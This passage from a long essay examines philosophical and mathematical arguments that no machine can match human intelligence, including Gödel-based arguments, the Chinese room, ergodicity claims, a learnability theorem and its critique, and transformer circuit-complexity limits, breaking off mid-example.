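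Dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, does not by itself refute the claim that a machine could match human intelligence. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he thinks the evidence on balance favours the view that the brain works mechanically. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine couldn't reproduce its effects. Dualism would refute the claim only if the mind changed what the brain does in ways that no program could even approximate. Chalmers finds little evidence that it does, but he doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

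## Arguments that no computer can match human intelligence

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used a theorem about arithmetic to argue that no program can do everything a person can. Kurt Gödel proved the theorem in 1931, and it concerns formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further formulas from them, so a clerk or a computer can check any proof without understanding it. The system is consistent if it never yields both a formula and that formula's negation. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves at least one true statement about whole numbers without a proof. In outline:

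1. Take a system F that covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Give every formula and every proof in F a code number, so that statements about what F can prove become statements about numbers.
2. Using this code, construct a formula G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.
3. Suppose F did contain a proof of G. Then F could also confirm by calculation that the proof exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would be inconsistent.
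4. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

G refers to itself, but it is also a statement of ordinary arithmetic. Mathematicians can write it as the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers, using a result that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970.

Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to machines. Suppose someone builds a machine to produce truths of arithmetic. Its built-in assumptions correspond to the axioms of a formal system and its operations to the rules, so it can produce only what that system can prove. The system has a formula G that the machine, if it is consistent, can never produce. But a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that she can do something the machine can't, and that the same argument applies to any other machine.

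Programmers could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result is a different machine with a new unprovable formula. They could have the machine add such formulas automatically and endlessly, but that procedure is also a program, so it has an unprovable formula too. Turing had already objected in 1950 that a person outdoes only one machine at a time, and that people also make mistakes. Lucas replied that outdoing one machine at a time is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine has to name a particular machine, and he could then find a formula that machine cannot prove.

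This argument would refute computationalism, but it would count much less against the claim that a machine could match human intelligence. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and that a machine could simulate any piece of mind-like behaviour. He denied only that one machine could simulate all of it, and he called the question the machine cannot answer niggling, even trivial. A program that outperformed every surgeon and novelist but could not show that its own Gödel formula is true would easily meet Amodei's standard of "almost all tasks". It would fall short only if human level means matching people at every task.

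### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Gödel's reasoning doesn't show that G is true. It shows that

if F is consistent, then G is true.

A system with a normal amount of arithmetic can prove this conditional statement too. In 1986 Natarajan Shankar had a computer program check a proof of Gödel's theorem. But if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. So the person gets further than the machine only if she knows that F is consistent, and she can't learn this from Gödel's argument. If someone handed her the giant polynomial equation without telling her where it came from, she would not know whether it had a solution.

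Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared. Mathematicians have good grounds for trusting some systems, such as ordinary arithmetic. But if a person is a machine, the system in question is all of her own mathematical reasoning, and history gives less reason to trust that. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a system on principles that seemed evident to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

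Lucas gave two main answers. The first was that an inconsistent machine would be prepared to assert anything, since everything follows from a contradiction in standard logic, whereas people are selective, treat their inconsistencies as mistakes, and drop a belief when it leads them into contradiction. He also thought that people have to assume their own consistency to think at all, and that they may support this assumption with informal arguments.

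The first answer works against a machine that contradicts itself freely, but not against one whose contradiction lies in a part of its reasoning it rarely uses. Frege's logic contained a contradiction, and he did not start believing that 2 + 2 = 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* also points to paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction doesn't make every statement provable. As for the second answer, needing to assume something doesn't make it true. A program that had run for a long time without errors could also make the same assumption about itself, on the same sort of informal grounds.

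Lucas would reply that such a program still follows rules and so still has a Gödel formula. That is correct, but Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems. A program that makes informed guesses will sometimes guess wrong, and the theorem doesn't prevent a fallible program from asserting its own formula. Turing remarked in 1947 that such theorems don't limit the intelligence of a machine that isn't claimed to be infallible.

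Other critics have argued that people have comparable limits. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but this doesn't show that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind than his colleagues. In 1967 Paul Benacerraf pointed out that nobody can construct a system's Gödel formula without knowing the system's rules. If the brain runs a program, the program may be so complicated that no one will ever write down its formula. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him write it down. Even if they did, he would still need to know that the program was consistent.

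Krajewski (2020) agrees with the critics that the argument against machines fails, but says Gödel's theorems do imply that we cannot prove our own consistency.

### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He rejected the idea that mathematicians might be running a program too complicated for them to understand. He argued that they don't rely on obscure rules, because they can break each step of a proof down until it is simple and obvious. But a step can be obvious even if the brain process that makes it seem obvious is extremely complicated, just as people recognize their mothers instantly but can't write down how they do it.

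The 1994 book contains a second argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considers more novel and interesting than the first, though most commentators had ignored it. This one does not require anyone to inspect the program:

1. Suppose that my mathematical reasoning is exactly captured by a formal system F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
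3. A sound system is consistent, so I can conclude that the Gödel formula of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that formula. But if I am F and know it, I can conclude only what F′ can prove.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever system F is.

Chalmers argues that the fault lies in the assumption that I know my reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whatever a mind is made of. Let H be the sentence "I will never be certain of H", and suppose I am certain that whatever I am certain of is true. If I were ever certain of H, H would be false and I would be certain of a falsehood, which I have ruled out. So I will never be certain of H, which means that H is true. But I have just proved H, so now I am certain of it, and that makes it false. Penrose's contradiction therefore gives no reason to reject the supposition that I am F rather than the supposition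 that I know I am sound.

Penrose's argument, if right, would have broader consequences than Lucas's. He thinks that conscious understanding in general, not just the recognition of Gödel formulas, depends on something no computation can reproduce. A program might then fall short at any task that needs understanding. Known quantum physics would not provide the non-computable process he needs, because a quantum computer can't calculate anything that a Turing machine couldn't calculate with enough time. He therefore has to suppose that physicists will discover such a process and that the brain uses it. Without the argument from Gödel, there is little reason to expect either.

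### The Chinese room

Searle wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) in response to a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people would say no, even though they weren't told. Schank's program could answer such questions because it contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it understood the stories.

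Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He follows the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to those that come in, identifying every symbol only by its shape. The people outside call the incoming symbols "stories" and "questions" and the outgoing ones "answers", but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

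According to the systems reply, Searle is only one component of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

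This answer isn't conclusive, because something inside a person can have a property that the person lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, though the man does not. Defenders of the systems reply can say that the memorized program is a second mind, which uses Searle's brain but doesn't share its knowledge with him. Searle thought this absurd. He argued that the second mind would know only that one squiggle follows another, and that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it gives the right answers, when the dispute is about whether right answers are enough for understanding. He is right that they don't settle whether the program understands Chinese, but his own failure to understand it doesn't show that the second mind fails too.

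The robot reply is that the room doesn't understand because its symbols have no connection with the things they refer to. If the computer were in a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbol for "hamburger" would have some connection with hamburgers, and it would understand. Searle first remarked that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still just matching shapes. People who accept the systems reply will again respond that the man inside isn't what is supposed to understand.

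Searle applied the same argument to a simulated brain. In this version, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes instead of shuffling paper, and the network has one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The right answers come out, but Searle found it absurd to think that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese.

Much of the example's force comes from picturing one man with a book. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token, so at one operation per second Searle would need more than 6,000 years per token. This doesn't refute his argument, which is about what is true in principle, but intuitions about a man with a rule book may not be a good guide to a process on that scale.

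Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, and it doesn't put any limit on performance. He stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. He also agreed that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if its behaviour were indistinguishable from a person's and they knew nothing more about it. In that paper he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. He was arguing against "strong AI", which he defined as the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Other writers use "strong AI" to mean a machine with all the abilities of a person, so readers who know that meaning can easily think Searle argued against such machines.

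An argument that machines will always perform worse than people needs some support other than Searle's Chinese room. In his example, the room converses perfectly in Chinese without understanding it, which contradicts the premise that perfect conversation requires understanding. If that premise were true, either the room would understand Chinese or no rule book could produce its answers, and in both cases the example would no longer show what Searle intended.

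Searle called the brain a machine, and said that an artificial device with the same causal powers could think. He left it to scientists to find out whether anything other than brain tissue has those powers. If he is right, running the right program isn't enough for a mind, so computationalism is false.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

Landgrebe and Smith do argue about performance. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith restated the case from their book, which Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had reviewed two years earlier. In his reconstruction, the core of the argument is:

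1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" for systems that evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, behave differently in different contexts and have no fixed set of possible states. They count every organism as complex. A laptop is complicated but not complex in this sense, because explicit equations capture its behaviour.

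For the formal version of premise 3, they rely on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for some quantity X, if the average of X over one very long history equals its average over all possible histories:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

In an ergodic process, the average over one long enough history is close to the average over all possible histories. Throws of a fair die are ergodic. One person who throws it a million times will average about 3.5, and so will a million people who throw it once each.

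Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Across all players, the average growth factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

a gain of 5% per round. But a player who wins about half the time has a growth factor per round of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. Suppose many people start with $100 each. After two rounds, a quarter of them have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36, so the average is $110.25 although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, but a typical player has about 50 cents, and only about one in seven is ahead. The average is that high because a few players become extraordinarily rich.

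The gamble is non-ergodic, but it is easy to model. Anyone can simulate it in a spreadsheet, and a few lines of algebra give the probability of every outcome. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this simple case is tractable and say that it doesn't generalize to real complex systems. But since a process can be non-ergodic and still be modeled mathematically, the difficulty must come from some other property of complex systems.

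### From changing data to impossibility

Training reduces a machine learning model's average error on a set of examples, and engineers hope that the error will also be small in use. Standard theory supports this hope if the examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use will always differ from the one in training. For example, conversations next year will concern events and purposes that didn't exist this year. They conclude that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour, so no amount of training will produce it.

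They are right to worry about changing conditions, which often cause trained systems to fail. But the argument has two gaps. First, a non-ergodic process need not involve any change of distribution. Suppose a box holds two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads will be either 90% or 10%, while the average over all possible histories is 50%, so the process is not ergodic. A program that has seen many such histories can still learn to predict a new one. After three heads in a row, for example, the first coin is 729 times as likely as the second. The program needs experience of many histories and the ability to work out which kind it is in.

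The other gap in the argument is that having no guarantee of success doesn't make failure certain. When the distribution changes, the usual theorem no longer applies, but the model may still do well if it has learned something that remains true. For example, a program that has learned the method for long multiplication will get the right answer for numbers unlike any in its training data. Experiments are needed to determine whether LLM training finds such methods, and for which tasks. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that constantly introduce new, unfamiliar material, so at least part of their case can be tested.

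### Whether an intelligent machine needs a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith reject the argument from physics, in which a computer simulates a brain and so does not have to learn from examples of human behaviour. They argue that modern physics does not support the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, but their main objection is that nobody could obtain the equations and starting conditions for the simulation, even if a computer could in principle run it. To simulate a brain at the quantum level, scientists would have to specify the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly responds to.

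Even copying a person's brain would probably require measuring far fewer than 10^26 particles, because the copy only has to behave as the person might have. If an intelligent machine did require that many measurements, Landgrebe and Smith would be right in practice, since nobody is likely to make them.

It also isn't obvious that a builder has to copy a brain. Evolution produced human brains without a model of one, by varying what already existed and keeping what worked. Engineers do something similar when they train a neural network by trial and error. They need a way to score the results, but no theory of how people get them. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without containing a model of a grandmaster's brain.

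Landgrebe and Smith could object that evolution worked on living matter in the real world, whereas a computer can only carry out a mathematical model. But this objection uses "model" in two senses. Every computer runs a model in the sense that every program is a mathematical object. It doesn't follow that the program has to be a model of the human brain. Their argument depends on this second sense, because they say nobody can model the brain. They could say instead that the program must model its complex environment. But then the same requirement ought to apply to people, who would fail it because they don't have adequate models of the weather, the economy or their own families.

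The argument from changing distributions raises the same problem for people. A person also learns from a limited sample of the past, through her own experience and whatever evolution built into her brain, and then has to act in a future that differs from it. If this difference made intelligence impossible, nobody would be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the cases are alike. They say the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

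People don't seem to do this without any preparation. A doctor who faces a new disease has studied many old ones, and a newborn baby, who really is unprepared, can cope with very little. People also do badly when conditions change enough. For example, experienced drivers from Britain look the wrong way when they cross a street in France. People are impressively good at applying old learning to new situations, and a program would need to match that ability, not to cope without any preparation.

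This claim is also in tension with their reply about physics. If the brain's dynamics are computable, which they don't deny, then the algorithm that describes the brain copes with a non-ergodic world as well as people do, so such a world can't be beyond the reach of every algorithm. If the dynamics aren't computable, they need an argument to show it, and ergodicity doesn't provide one. Their remaining objection to simulating a brain is that even a perfect simulation would follow only one course of events and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But an actual person also follows only one course of events, and the machine only has to match a person.

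The remaining claim is that people will never find the program, by analysis or by search. Rapaport distinguishes an "epistemic" version, that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, from a "logical" version, that no mathematics ever could. He thinks that Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical version but give evidence only for the epistemic one. They compare their result to the proof that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will stop, but that proof derives a contradiction from assuming that such an algorithm exists, and they have nothing equivalent. To rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook on complex systems that describes such systems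 as algorithmic.

Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. For self-driving cars, they ask for the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't come close to. Rapaport would instead compare the number of serious accidents that self-driving cars and human drivers have. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, and he suggests that a mind that tried to take everything into account couldn't act. Engineers can also build things they can't fully analyse. Steam engines are complex systems by Landgrebe and Smith's own account, and they worked well enough to power the Industrial Revolution.

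Landgrebe and Smith could fairly respond that partial models sometimes fail badly, and that nobody has shown that one good enough for human-level intelligence is within reach. The possibility of new mathematics also isn't evidence that anyone will discover it. But they claim that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, so they need to rule out both a good enough partial model and new mathematics. In 2026, Rapaport still found no generally accepted argument that any essential part of cognition is beyond computation, though he set aside felt experience as a possible exception.

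Rapaport is more sympathetic to their doubts about current methods. He compares their book to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, when a rocket would do. The ladder stands for methods including statistical learning by neural networks, which he accepts may be insufficient by itself. In 2024 he thought language models lacked a real ability to remember, reason, plan and revise their beliefs. But he pointed out that nobody had shown these abilities to be uncomputable, and he hoped to supply them by combining neural networks with older programs that reason with explicit symbols.

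## Whether human thinking can be learned from data in reasonable time

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a program that thinks like a person might exist and still be impossible to find. They grant computationalism, and so accept that some algorithm, possibly a fast one, generates human behaviour. But they claim to prove that no method could learn this algorithm from data about people, or even a very poor imitation of it, without an astronomical amount of time or data.

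Someone who accepts van Rooij and colleagues' argument can believe that a human-level program exists and still reject every kind of machine learning as a way to get one. Van Rooij and colleagues instead use computationalism to test theories of the mind, which doesn't require building one. For example, if a psychologist proposes that people choose by comparing every possible plan, a computer scientist can show that the comparison would take longer than a lifetime, and the psychologist then has to revise the theory.

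### The learning problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and can collect examples of human behaviour that contain no errors or bias. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n binary digits, with something a person did in it.

Van Rooij and colleagues call her problem AI-by-Learning. She receives examples from a distribution D and a limit K on the length of her program. She must find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that satisfies

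Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, so random guessing succeeds at a rate of |Bₛ|/|B|. She only has to beat that rate by ε(n), and her method only has to work with probability δ(n). Both numbers may be tiny as long as they are "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough.

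Suppose that 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in any given situation. Random guessing then succeeds 5% of the time. With situations of 1,000 digits and d = 2, the required margin over chance is one in a million, so a program that behaved like a person 5.0001% of the time would pass. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately chose such a weak requirement. They reason that if meeting even this one is intractable, real engineers, who have messy data and higher ambitions, must face a harder problem.

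### The proof

The proof uses a reduction to show that a fast (polynomial-time) method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for a second problem, which computer scientists already know to be hard.

The second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, has nothing to do with people. The solver gets a size limit k and a way of drawing examples (x, y), where x is a string of n binary digits and y is a single digit. The solver also gets a promise that one of two things is true:

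1. Some fast program of size at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
2. No program of size at most k, however slow, predicts y correctly with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the extra term in the second case is about 10^-30, so in practice no program of that size does better than a coin toss. The solver has to determine which case holds.

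*NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that telling perfect performance from random guessing is NP-hard, although the task seems easy. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as timetabling exams so that no student has two at once. The whole argument assumes that no such method exists, even one that makes random choices. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

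The reduction goes as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so random guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program does clearly better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

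If a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a δ(n) probability of producing a program that beats guessing. When δ(n) is 1%, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. If no small program beats guessing, M can't produce one, however often it runs. A million fresh examples are enough to distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50%. So M would give a fast and reliable method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and if no such method exists, M doesn't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

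### What the theorem would rule out

The theorem isn't specific to LLMs. If it held for human behaviour, it would rule out every fast method of learning from examples of that behaviour, including methods nobody has thought of. Van Rooij and colleagues extend the conclusion to large parts of the mind, such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers couldn't get around it by learning the parts separately and combining them, because that would itself be a fast method of learning the whole.

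To explain why chatbots seem so human, they call today's systems "decoys" that look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. They expect this to continue however much the systems improve.

They also say that Ingenia may use any means to produce her program, but in the formal problem she gets only examples of what people do. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a team that scanned a brain, or a program that learned to write code by running it and seeing whether it worked, because both would have other information. The theorem is also about behaving like a person, which isn't the same as being as capable as one. A chess program that beats people with moves no person would consider isn't human-like, but it plays chess at least as well as people do.

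### One distribution or all of them

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues uses D for two different distributions. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance case supplies. In their appendix, they assume a method M that works "regardless of the distribution", provided that a computer can efficiently draw examples from that distribution.

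Ingenia only needs a method that works on people, and it may fail on everything else. If it does, step 3 of the reduction fails, because M may return nothing useful from the Perfect-vs-Chance examples even when a perfect program exists. The proof does work for a learner that can handle any distribution, but then it shows only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn. Leslie Valiant made that point in 1984.

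Guerzhoy tests the proof on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories such as breeds of dog. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "category" leaves every other part of it unchanged. It would therefore show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network that classified them well.

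Guerzhoy adds a much simpler task, in case ImageNet is an intractable problem that someone happened to solve anyway. The task is to say whether the average brightness of an image is below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can average the pixels of each example and find the threshold that separates the two groups, which is fast for images of any size. Suppose this learner is used as M in the reduction, and the labels in a Perfect-vs-Chance case depend on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. The average of all the digits is almost useless for predicting those labels, so the learner does no better than chance and the reduction wrongly answers that no good program exists. The reduction fails here even though brightness is easy to learn.

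*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. That year van Rooij and Guest restated the theorem for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* and wrote that the sun would die out before machine learning produced AGI. They don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection there, but in a footnote they limit the theorem to performance across all domains and accept that AI systems may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". That would exempt ImageNet, but nothing in the proof supports the exemption, because the reduction works even when the task is as well circumscribed as choosing a single yes-or-no label.

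### Hard problems with easy cases

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a confusion about satisfiability, the best-known NP-hard problem. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. The only known methods that always work can take a time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. But if no clause has more than two parts, the problem is easy. Take these three clauses:

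- A or B
- not A, or C
- not B, or not C

If A is true, the second clause forces C to be true and the third forces B to be false, and all three clauses then hold. Each choice sets off a chain of forced moves, which a computer can follow quickly even with millions of clauses. This list is therefore easy to solve, even though satisfiability is NP-hard. NP-hardness means that no fast method solves every case, if P ≠ NP as is generally believed, but it doesn't determine which cases are hard.

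Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players nearly always make legal moves, and people who write English rarely produce strings like "xqz vvk". A learner can exploit regularities like these if it has a suitable inductive bias, which is a tendency to prefer some rules to others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs such a bias. Suppose a learner must give one of two labels to each of the eight possible strings of three binary digits, and has seen the right label for seven. Exactly two rules fit those seven labels, and they disagree about the eighth string, so a learner with no preference between rules can only guess.

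The 2012 ImageNet network had a strong bias. It scanned every part of a photograph with the same small filters, which amounts to assuming that neighbouring pixels are related and that a dog looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. This assumption suits photographs but would be useless for Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy thinks any proof about human behaviour would have to deal with learners whose biases happen to suit that behaviour. He accepts that people may never discover such biases, but nobody has proved that they can't.

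In other theoretical work, too, learnability depends on the distribution of the data. Hirahara and Nanashima have used a notion of compression to characterize the distributions of sequences for which a fast method of inductive inference exists. A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would need to show that it falls outside some such class of distributions.

### Attempts to repair the proof

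One repair would be to show that human behaviour is close enough to arbitrary for the reduction to work. But nobody has a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and without one it's hard to see how to prove this.

The size limit in Perfect-vs-Chance is a further weakness. In the cases Hirahara uses, it is easy to find a rule that fits the data. The perfect program, when there is one, computes an odd-or-even rule, such as "y is 1 if an odd number of the digits in positions 3, 17 and 40 are 1". Each example gives one equation about which positions matter, and Gaussian elimination, the standard way of solving simultaneous equations, can solve them. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job. An engineer who can use a longer program doesn't have to solve that problem, and companies don't need their AI to be the shortest program possible. Hirahara describes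 a fundamental obstacle to proving NP-hardness when the learner may use any fast program.

Cryptography fills this gap, though it requires a different unproven assumption. A pseudorandom function is a scrambling rule that anyone with its secret key can apply quickly. Without the key, no fast test can distinguish its outputs from random digits. A fast learner that predicted the outputs better than chance would be such a test, so no fast learner can do it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) traces this observation to Valiant's 1984 paper. The argument holds however long the learner's program is, so the general conclusion that some quickly computed functions can't be learned quickly is rather secure.

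People can also apply such functions by hand, given enough time, so a defender of the theorem could argue that human behaviour includes a part that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy has several answers. A person who encrypts a message by hand writes down intermediate steps, and the method may be easy to learn if the data include them. The data may also include a textbook or a computer program that explains the method. If the data leave out both the working and the key, the output is impossible to predict, but this failure isn't interesting because another person couldn't predict the output either. To match people, a machine would have to encrypt a message when given the key, which ordinary software has done for decades.

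### What remains open

Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is unlearnable, though he says nobody has shown that it is learnable either. He also agrees with them that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who calls it inevitable should provide a procedure guaranteed to find the program in a realistic time, and no AI company has produced one. This demand is fair, and it doesn't depend on the theorem.

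AI-by-Learning only requires a system to do better than random guessing, so some evidence from existing chatbots is relevant. There are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 letters and spaces. Even if a trillion of them were sensible replies to some remark, random guessing would hit one less than once in 10^16 tries. A chatbot that gave a human-like reply one time in a hundred would do far better, and the judges who usually took GPT-4.5 for the human in Jones and Bergen's five-minute chats were presumably reading replies that a person might have written. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's systems fail to meet even this low standard, but a system can make the many errors that careful tests find and still do far better than random guessing.

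They could answer that five minutes of chat is short, and that learning starts to fail as situations get longer and more complicated. That is a legitimate reading of the mathematics, since intractability is about how difficulty grows. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens, so on this reading we can't use it to determine whether any particular system will fall short.

Children are also hard to reconcile with the theorem if it is about human behaviour in particular. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a newborn's brain runs a learning algorithm that takes in examples of what people do, along with much else, and after some years produces human behaviour. Evolution has given this algorithm an excellent inductive bias, but a theorem about all possible methods still has to cover it. Unlike Ingenia, a child can also act and see what happens.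 But machines can do that too, so this difference can't support the claim that engineers will fail whatever they try.

Evolution had to find that algorithm. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that anyone who thinks physical processes produced people, but that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, has to believe either that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth or that the usual belief about NP-hard problems is false. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the usual belief, as a minority of computer scientists already do. It seems simpler to doubt that producing such creatures was intractable. Evolution didn't have to solve every case of a general problem, and the case it did solve may have been one of the easier ones.

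## What a language model can compute, alone and with external tools

Even if training could find a program that matches human intelligence, an LLM might be unable to run it. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network. If a widely held mathematical conjecture is true, a transformer that has to answer immediately can't do some calculations that anyone can do with a pencil, at least when the input is long. This limit disappears if the model can write enough intermediate text before answering or use an external memory.

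### Why an immediate answer takes a fixed number of steps

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and revises all the lists together, layer by layer. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other positions to position i by computing the weighted average

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

In a language model, j and m run over position i and all the positions before it. The layer calculates a "query" q, a "key" k and a "value" v for each position from the numbers already at that position. The number of entries in a query is d. Positions whose keys match the query well get large weights. For example, in "Anna put the letter in her bag", the position of "her" might give most of its weight to "Anna". A small network then processes the result at each position separately.

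The layer does this at every position at once. A model with 100 layers therefore processes both a ten-word question and a 300-page contract in 100 rounds. The contract gets more work in each round but no extra rounds, which is a problem if each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if a certain kind of circuit can solve it. The circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A gate may have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the length n of the problem's input. But the circuit's depth, the largest number of gates on any path from input to output, can't grow with n.

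The proof turns the transformer into such a circuit. It assumes that the number of bits in each of the network's numbers is proportional to log n, which grows very slowly (the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20). Circuits of fixed depth can add, multiply and average n numbers of this size, so each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Because the number of layers is also fixed, the depth of the whole circuit doesn't depend on n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit remains even if the network's arithmetic is far more precise than is practical.

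TC0 includes multiplication and sorting, so the theorem doesn't explain why LLMs make mistakes when they multiply long numbers. Problems that are probably outside TC0 include checking whether a driver can get from one address to another in a city of one-way streets, and checking whether a string of symbols fits a given grammar. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may still solve short cases of such problems easily, because the theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit.

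They trace the limit to the parallel design that makes it practical to train transformers on huge amounts of text. They speculate that any equally parallel design would have similar limits.

### Following five cups

Suppose five identical cups have the letters A to E on their undersides and stand in that order. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 4, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 3. The order changes as follows:

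ABCDE → ADCBE → BDCAE → BDEAC → EDBAC

The problem is to determine whether a list of n swaps returns the cups to their original order. Anyone with a pencil can solve it by writing down the new order after each swap, keeping track of only five letters at a time.

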